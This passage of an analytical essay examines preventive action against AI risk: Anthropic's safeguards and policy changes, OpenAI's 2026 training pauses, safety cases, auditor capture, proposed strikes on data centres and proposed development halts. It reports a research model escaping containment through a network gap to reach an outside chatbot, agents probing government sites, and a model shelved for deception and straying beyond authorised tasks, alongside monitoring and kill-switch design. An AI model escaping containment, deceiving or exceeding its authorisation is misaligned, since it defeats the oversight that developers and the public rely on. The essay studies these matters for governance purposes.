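
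Sonnet 3.7 was well below the threshold but had improved, so Anthropic had already decided to add safeguards to its next top model whether or not tests proved they were needed. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to learn from early mistakes.

The drawbacks were small enough to justify acting despite the uncertainty. The main safeguard was a set of AI filters that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. The filters required a "moderate" amount of extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic also said that it might return to its ordinary protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

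The weak point was that Anthropic judged its own model and safeguards. The eleven-month gap in its weapons filter shows that a trigger can work even if the action it starts fails.

#### What became of the policy

The decision came under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The first version, from September 2023, also promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique from May 2025, points out that the version in force at Opus 4's release did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

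The lapse mattered because the promise was meant to ensure that the next trigger was set before anyone needed it. Anthropic announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 protections, but outsiders had no full published standard to check that claim against.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in the policy's third version. It dropped its promise to stop on its own if its safeguards fell short, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports.

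The argument about rivals is serious, but it applies to almost any costly safeguard, and it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The new policy relies less on fixed triggers and more on the company's overall judgement of risk. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited its 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. METR later reviewed the report and found it far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic had brought in filters in 2025 because it could not rule out a danger, but it did not stop training in 2026 despite the same kind of uncertainty.

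### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026, and each case shows a different kind of trigger.

| Decision | Evidence | Trigger | Cost | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Break-in at Hugging Face; early signs that a coming model, Astra, had critical hacking ability | Management's judgement of the two together | Two weeks of some training; largest run on hold; extra monitoring | Better security for each task; more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
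| September pause | A research model reached an outside chatbot | A monitoring alert | Eleven days of training and evaluation; one abandoned run | Tested repairs and further simulated attacks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Poor results in alignment tests | Falling short of company standards | A planned October release | A later model came out instead |

#### The August pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, without first establishing that the model had reached the Critical level.

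OpenAI had imposed some restrictions earlier. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its research models in ways that could execute code or reach the internet, then allowed tasks to resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and said the security changes had brought "great cost and delays".

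Staff could tell when an ordinary task was ready to restart, because it had to meet a defined security standard. But for the largest planned run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" and did not specify how much, so nobody outside could later judge whether it had restarted the run too soon.

One of the August rules was a good small trigger. If the monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the activity. Requiring staff to show that the activity is safe is reasonable here because stopping one run for a few hours does little harm.

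#### The September pause

On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, far later than the August rule allowed.

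OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It planned to resume after testing its repairs and running more simulated attacks. It also decided to restart the affected model's training from scratch. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a looser public condition, that work would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to "hit pause" again.

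OpenAI later added a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the control operates at the level of the computing system, so it works even if researchers have not written a stop function into their programs. If the control breaks down, frontier research models stop producing output, which is a sensible response to the failure on 20 September.

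#### The shelved release

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

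This was the best-timed of the three decisions because OpenAI stopped the release after testing the model, before customers could use it. Both pauses followed a breach, and waiting for a breach is tolerable only if people can survive it and repair the damage. But OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1, ran the tests and judged the result, so the public can't tell how far the model fell short or how much better its successor was.

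No list of specific triggers covers every failure, so a policy also needs a general one, such as pausing whenever a model does something serious that no existing test would have caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

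### Safety cases

Requiring a safety case reverses the usual trigger, because work stops unless someone can justify continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aerospace, nuclear and car engineers have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release.

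OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers cannot easily predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company controls models from training to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a safety review must examine both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from isolated research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

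The evidence has to change between stages. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so the argument relies on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use a model in their daily work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation protects much less at that stage, so the argument has to rely more on how the model behaves.

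Under OpenAI's September guidelines, according to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not help write the case must look for its flaws and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the case.

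The 2002 Iraq estimate went wrong even though it included written dissents, so the duty to answer the dissenting report matters more than the report itself. Letting a single reviewer veto a training run also makes it harder for a majority to approve a doubtful one. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model. Khlaaf and Myers West object more generally that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering and stripped them of their meaning. In their view, nobody can answer "How safe is safe enough?" until society has agreed on how much risk to tolerate. Reviewers with no such limit can approve a weak case without breaking any rule.

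OpenAI has since proposed that all developers agree to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds (post of 29 November, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Under a shared rule, a company that stopped would lose less ground to competitors. But the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) points out, who would verify that a company can spot risky behaviour.

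### Buchanan and Keohane on who decides

Buchanan and Keohane address the same problem in the case of war in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They reject both a complete ban on preventive force and letting each state decide for itself when to use it. Under their proposal, a state would have to present its evidence to the UN Security Council before attacking. If the Council failed to act, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies bound by similar rules. After the attack, an impartial body would investigate whether the state's claims had been true, and a state that had attacked without good grounds would face penalties.

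The steps depend on each other, because a government that expects investigators to see its files afterwards has a reason to check its sources before it attacks. In February 2003 Colin Powell presented the American case on Iraq to the Security Council and did not persuade most of its members. The United States invaded anyway, found no stockpiles and faced no formal penalty. It could have vetoed any penalty the Council proposed, so the plan can work only if powerful states accept its rules before they know whom the rules will hurt.

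#### Private evidence

Before a major training run or a costly restriction, AI companies and governments that cannot publish their evidence could give a dated file to reviewers who have security clearance and a duty to protect trade secrets. The file would contain their estimate of the risk, the evidence, any dissenting views and a few predictions that others can soon check. The public would know that the file existed, and nobody could rewrite the reasons later.

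A moratorium is harder to review afterwards than a decision to go ahead with training. The Iraq Survey Group could search Iraq because the invasion had opened the country, but nobody can inspect a model that a moratorium prevented. Reviewers could still check whether officials described the evidence accurately and whether their short-term predictions came true. If a model has been trained, they can also examine its logs, its test results and any harm it caused.

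Penalties for being wrong need the most change, because many well-judged actions still turn out to be false alarms. In the earlier example, the action cost 2 and removed a fifth of a possible loss of 100. A fine of 2 for every false alarm would raise the decision-maker's threshold from 10% to about 18%. A higher threshold may be welcome in war, where an attacker puts much of the harm on foreigners. But an AI company already bears the cost of an unnecessary pause, while much of the risk of continuing falls on other people. Penalties in AI should therefore be for concealing evidence, misleading reviewers or ignoring one's own triggers, not for pausing in good faith.

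Preventing the worst harms has to depend mainly on the review before a decision, because no penalty can follow human extinction and no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic.

#### Slow or captured reviewers

Outside review can be too slow. No panel could have met in the few hours that the September run continued, and METR's October review of Anthropic covered models from mid-July. A practical answer is to let any of several employees, or an automatic system, stop a run at once, but require outsiders to approve the restart. In September OpenAI both stopped the work and decided when its repairs were good enough. Under this system it would have needed outside approval on 1 October. Reviewers would need a deadline and a duty to give reasons, because otherwise a short pause could become a moratorium that nobody had voted for.

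Reviewers may also come to serve the industry they review, because they depend on companies for access and information and may hope to work for them later. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that the AI industry's lobbying already gives it more influence over American policy than science advisers have usually had. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, but such institutions answer to politicians. Condon reports that President Trump, who thinks fears of AI are overblown, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

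There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

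AI regulators could copy the common fund and the repeat tests fairly easily. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can examine a frontier model and many of their staff know people at the companies. Methods for measuring whether a model would deceive its developers are also much less settled than methods for measuring smoke from a chimney, so two teams might disagree without either being corrupt. Regulators could keep the disagreement useful by having both teams record what they would count as a failure before they see any results.

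## Worked example: attacking a rival's data centres

A military attack on another country's data centres would literally be preventive war, so the tests for such wars apply to it directly.

### Who has proposed what

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China are already in this situation, because frontier projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want to turn this situation into a stable system of deterrence.

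In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the best case for MAIM. They are most worried about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might even be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. People would also be especially likely to lose control of AI during a recursion. If each side knows that the other would sabotage a recursion, perhaps neither will start one, and neither will have to attack.

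Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Time, 2023) is about a different harm. He expects sufficiently powerful AI, built by anyone under anything like present conditions, to kill everyone. He calls for an international agreement to end all large training runs, including those of governments and militaries. If a country outside the agreement builds a large computing cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He later explained that he meant conventional weapons, and that members should strike even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. His best argument is that a ban protects nobody if one country can ignore it, and that countries are less likely to go to war by mistake if they know in advance what will provoke an attack.

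Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. At an online event a week later, Stokes said that the Defense Department and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes.

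Some headlines went further. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summed up the idea as "simply bomb their data centers". The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. Stokes does discuss strikes as an option, but a French report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him calling them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The best argument for his exercise is that officials who might face this choice should think it through beforehand, and might find that no form of attack would work.

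### The harm and its imminence

China using AI to dominate others and AI escaping human control are different harms, which require separate evidence and justify different actions. If the danger is loss of control, recursive self-improvement is as threatening in the United States as in China. The United States could not use that danger to justify bombing Chinese data centres while its own companies trained more capable models. Yudkowsky avoids this inconsistency because his proposed ban would apply to everyone.

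Domination requires several steps. CNAS stresses that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the government would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might not be feasible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China reaches AGI well before the United States, a 30% chance that this gives it decisive superiority, and a 50% chance that it then uses that superiority to subjugate others. The probability of domination is then 3%. These figures are invented, but anyone who proposes a strike should be able to give their own estimates.

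A rule that lets a state attack whoever is about to win the AI race would currently also let China attack American data centres, since American models are some months ahead.

No Chinese attack is on its way, so a strike would fail the Caroline test. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that powerful states will see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. They argue that seeking such control can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Here "imminent" means that this is the last chance to act, a sense American officials also relied on in the 2026 war with Iran. But a threat can be imminent in this sense without the rival intending to attack. A government might seek superintelligence to become richer, or because it fears that another country will get there first.

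### What a rival can observe

Large data centres are easier to find than many weapons laboratories. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the buildings and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require owners to hand over logs of chip use. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing and how close a project is to success.

| What a rival needs to know | Nuclear weapons programme | Frontier AI |
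|---|---|---|
| Where the work happens | Sites may be small or underground | Large data centres are hard to hide |
| What the site is for | Inspectors can measure how far uranium is enriched | The same chips can train a model or serve customers |
| How close it is to success | A bomb needs a roughly known amount of material | Nobody knows how much computing power is enough |
| What inspection gives away | Military secrets | Military and commercial secrets |

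Jason Ross Arnold describes both errors in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a better algorithm that needs fewer chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

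Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. METR had deep access to Anthropic's evidence, yet could say only that it was plausible the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less evidence.

Inspections could help, but they could also expose secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same tension with AI, where each extra measure of assurance may reveal valuable secrets.

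Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body check the records. It would give each side warning without limiting what either could build. Daley thinks such a bargain is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to last. A leader that expected a decisive advantage would have no reason to join. Monitoring is therefore hardest to agree on in the situation MAIM is meant for.

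### Rational attacks on programmes that do not exist

Poor monitoring can lead to war even between rational states. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models two states, one of which can invest in military power, with a delay before the investment takes effect. If the other state can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails because the threat of attack deters the build-up. If it can't, the first state is tempted to build in secret, and the other, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

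In an invented example, a rival would lose 20 by running a secret weapons programme and gain 100 if the programme succeeded. The rival would lose 50 if attacked, whether or not it had a programme. The state that fears the programme would lose 10 by attacking and 100 if the programme succeeded. It has a 50% chance of detecting a real programme, and always attacks if it detects one.

If the state attacked only after detecting something, the rival would gain from building in secret, by an average of

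0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5.

If the state always attacked when it found nothing, the rival would have no reason to build and there would be nothing to attack, so that policy is not stable either. In the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the rival builds about 18% of the time, and the state attacks 20% of the time when it finds nothing. Nine out of ten of those attacks hit a rival with no programme. The state still does no worse by attacking than by holding back, because losing 10 to avert a loss of 100 breaks even when the probability of a programme is 10%.

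Better detection can prevent all of this. If the state could detect 60% of programmes, the rival would lose 10 on average by building in secret, so it would not build and the state would have no reason to attack.

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) applies the model to the 2003 invasion. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders no longer trusted their agencies to detect threats in time, and they expected a war with Iraq to cost little. They did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme, because it could have done enormous damage with conventional weapons. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake accepts that the model adds to the explanation but blames the war largely on bias and self-delusion. Both accounts can be partly right, because a state can respond sensibly to a foolish estimate of a war's cost, and the White House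 had badly underestimated the cost of Iraq.

The model explains why states attack but does not justify attacking. Debs and Monteiro opposed a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, which they thought would be costly and unlikely to end the programme. In the case of AI, poor information and the possibility of a large shift in power make an attack more likely, but a war with China would cost far more than the United States expected the Iraq war to cost, which makes an attack less likely. If attacking cost 60 in the example instead of 10, the state would need to be at least 60% sure that the programme existed.

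### How much danger a strike would remove

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage could do more than delay a determined rival. Developers can restart a damaged training run from the last good copy. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. It would also be hard to destroy enough of the hardware with bombs. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither cyberattacks nor physical strikes stopped AI development. These exercises are weak evidence, because their results depend on what their designers assume.

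Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that they have excellent researchers but are held back by a shortage of computing power. If so, destroying their chips could set them back a long way. But Anthropic also says they have kept up by exploiting gaps in export controls and by distillation, which means using an American model's answers to train a model that imitates it. The United States can act against both without killing anyone, so a strike would not be a last resort.

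A strike could not destroy what Chinese researchers had learned, or copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. China might also respond as Iraq did after Osirak, by starting a larger and more secret programme.

Deterrence has a related weakness. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky methods. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it means that sabotage may remove only a small share of the danger.

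### Retaliation

China has nuclear weapons and would probably see an attack on its largest data centres as an act of war. As before, the break-even probability can't be lower than q/r, where q is now the chance that a strike starts a war as bad as the harm it is meant to prevent.

| Chance of such a war (q) | Share of danger removed (r) | Lowest possible break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
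| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |

The invented 3% estimate of Chinese domination passes only in the top row, and that row leaves out the people the strike would kill and any smaller war it might start. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already at war with the United States, so the episode is weak evidence of how a nuclear power at peace would react.

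Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds sufficiently powerful AI, and at a probability near 100%, the strike he proposes passes in every row of the table. His reasoning from that estimate is sound, but the estimate is far above the experts' median of 3% in the 2022 tournament. His plan also assumes that a coalition of nuclear powers has already accepted his view of the danger. If they had accepted it after examining the evidence, the case for force would be much stronger than it is now.

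Threatening to strike is dangerous too. Arnold describes how each side might expect the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first.

### The missing trigger

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to do what the line is meant to prevent without crossing it, others must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must understand it.

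Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line. But AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and that share can keep rising in small steps, none of which looks like a reason for war. American companies might also cross the line first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could automate its research without outsiders knowing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. Stokes's proposed exercise uses that threshold, and he warns that AGI might emerge gradually and without anyone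 being able to observe it.

### How far the proponents' replies succeed

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility into rivals' AI projects comes from the race to superintelligence and would be dangerous with or without MAIM. They may be right, but bad intelligence is still a poor basis for an attack, whatever caused it. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to detect it and respond. If it took days, as some critics think possible, even a good monitoring system could be too slow.

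Supporters of sabotage hope that the threat of it will push states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival that refuses transparency and protects its data centres would confirm its hostile intentions. This repeats the mistake analysts made about Iraq, when they treated denial as a sign of guilt. Any state whose rivals threaten to sabotage its data centres has good reason to protect them, whether or not it plans to dominate anyone, so protecting them is little evidence of hostile intent (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

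Their case for limited sabotage is better. A government could begin with small covert attacks and go further only if the rival carried on. This approach best addresses the risk of retaliation, since, as Stokes suggests in a passage Wilkins quotes, a cyberattack might not provoke a large-scale response. It also requires less evidence, because a mistaken cyberattack on a cloud service does much less harm than a mistaken air strike. But it doesn't establish that the threat is imminent or supply an agreed trigger, and it probably removes less of the danger. Wildeford adds, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that states may find it hard to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works without attribution, but a state may retaliate against a country it wrongly blames.

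Some critics would move the red line to something more visible. MIRI suggests the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor both, but a red line there would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. RAND has described a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its own AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI weapons, without trying to stop a rival's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. These measures need much weaker evidence than a strike because a false alarm would not kill anyone. Diplomacy is also an option, since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

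The exercise Stokes recommends is cheap enough to be worth holding even if the danger is very unlikely. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of a similar exercise, in which participants advising the president receive intelligence that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In some runs of any new exercise, the organisers should secretly give participants false intelligence to see whether they notice before recommending an attack.

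## Worked example: halting frontier AI development

A government that rejects bombing a rival's data centres can still halt frontier development at home, or agree with other governments to halt it everywhere. Either would be preventive action, but would work mainly through laws and treaties.

### The proposals and their status

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon all signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026, more than 71,000 people had joined them. The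 statement has no legal force and does not specify who would decide when its conditions are met.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned a similar demand into a bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet department has written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

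The bill's summary defines superintelligence much more broadly than the 2025 signatories, who mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Under the bill, a system qualifies if it matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, which models have already shown in laboratories. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a court would apply the bill's wording.

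The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

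Congress also has cheaper options, such as preparing for a halt without starting one. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action.

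Many have called for international limits, but there is no binding halt. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. A group of heads of state then issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In response, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) in *We must pressure AI companies*. Popular video makers are promoting *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, Team Human's petition for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

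Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a more detailed plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

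| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Development and use of superintelligence | Nothing, because the ban is permanent |
| Sanders–Casar pause | "Advanced" AI development | A new department and its safety rules |
| Lifland's plan | American AI research and development | Failed talks with a China set on racing |

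### The case for halting now

The argument for acting before there is proof has five premises:

1. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, would be irreversible.
2. AI may improve faster than anyone can collect and check evidence about its dangers.
3. Clear proof of the danger may arrive too late to act on.
4. A halt, unlike a war, kills no one.
5. A government can lift a halt if the danger turns out to be small.

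If all five are true, humanity could lose everything by wrongly delaying a halt, but only some years of progress by halting unnecessarily. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it.

#### Irreversible loss

The blogger wolajacy (2026) answers in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would also be a permanent loss, and worse than a moderate risk of extinction. People alive today would die of things that such an AI might have cured.

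This objection is strong against a permanent ban, but much weaker against a pause of a year or two. Its strength also depends on what someone values. If only people now alive matter, dying in an AI catastrophe is worse than dying of old age only because it comes sooner. Anyone who also wants humanity to continue will think extinction far worse, because humanity survives ordinary deaths.

#### Progress and evidence

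At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Governments rarely work that fast. The Department of Homeland Security opened about a year and a half after the September 11 attacks, and Congress assembled it largely from existing agencies.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object that such measurements mostly cover tasks with easily checked answers. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. If AI can't yet do open-ended research, it may be further from improving itself than the charts suggest.

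That is a good reason not to treat the hundredfold figure as a forecast of danger. But the results of some dangerous skills are easy to check. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so a model can practise hacking the way it practises mathematics. The objection is therefore stronger against fears of runaway self-improvement than against fears of cyberattacks.

#### Late proof

In October 2002 President Bush said of Iraq that the United States could not wait for a smoking gun "that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud", but Iraq turned out to have no nuclear programme. The argument that proof may come too late applies equally to real and imaginary dangers, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

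Supporters of a halt can reply that a government should act before it has proof, as long as it has some evidence. In early 2003, inspectors were searching Iraq for weapons of mass destruction and finding none, which was partial evidence that Iraq did not have them. Supporters of a halt therefore need evidence that would be less likely if AI were safe. The network intrusions of 2026 are some evidence of this kind, though they do little to show that models have hidden goals.

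Opponents of a halt can also argue that governments still have time for audits and better tests before deciding. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, holds that there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. But this is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it deserves no more trust than a forecast of catastrophe.

#### Deaths from a halt

A halt could still lead to deaths by delaying medical progress. Supporters can answer that the government would not be killing the patients who died, and that it could exempt medical AI systems. The first answer matters a great deal under McMahan's account of who may be killed in defence, but less to someone who simply counts deaths.

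If members enforced a treaty by bombing data centres, as Yudkowsky proposes, the bombing would also have to meet the standards for preventive war.

#### Lifting the halt

Even a halt meant to be temporary might be hard to undo. According to wolajacy, recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, which would be difficult to restart once it slowed. A pause would then "probably" mean an AI winter, a long period of reduced funding and interest.

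Grace thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that could help them so much. This argument is convincing over a century but less so over ten years, because investors might wait a long time before they resume funding projects that a government could close at any moment.

Decker and wolajacy have different halts in mind. Decker warns that if the leading companies paused, trailing ones would catch up and take greater risks, which assumes that those rivals would keep getting funding. The AI winter that wolajacy describes is more likely if every company stops. The same halt is therefore unlikely to cause both problems in full.

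The premise that a government can lift a halt does not hold for the Sanders–Casar ban, which is permanent. It holds only partly for their pause, which ends once a department exists and has written its rules, regardless of what anyone has learned about the danger by then. An administration could delay the rules for years if it disliked AI, or publish weak ones within weeks if it liked AI.

### The comparison with the Iraq war

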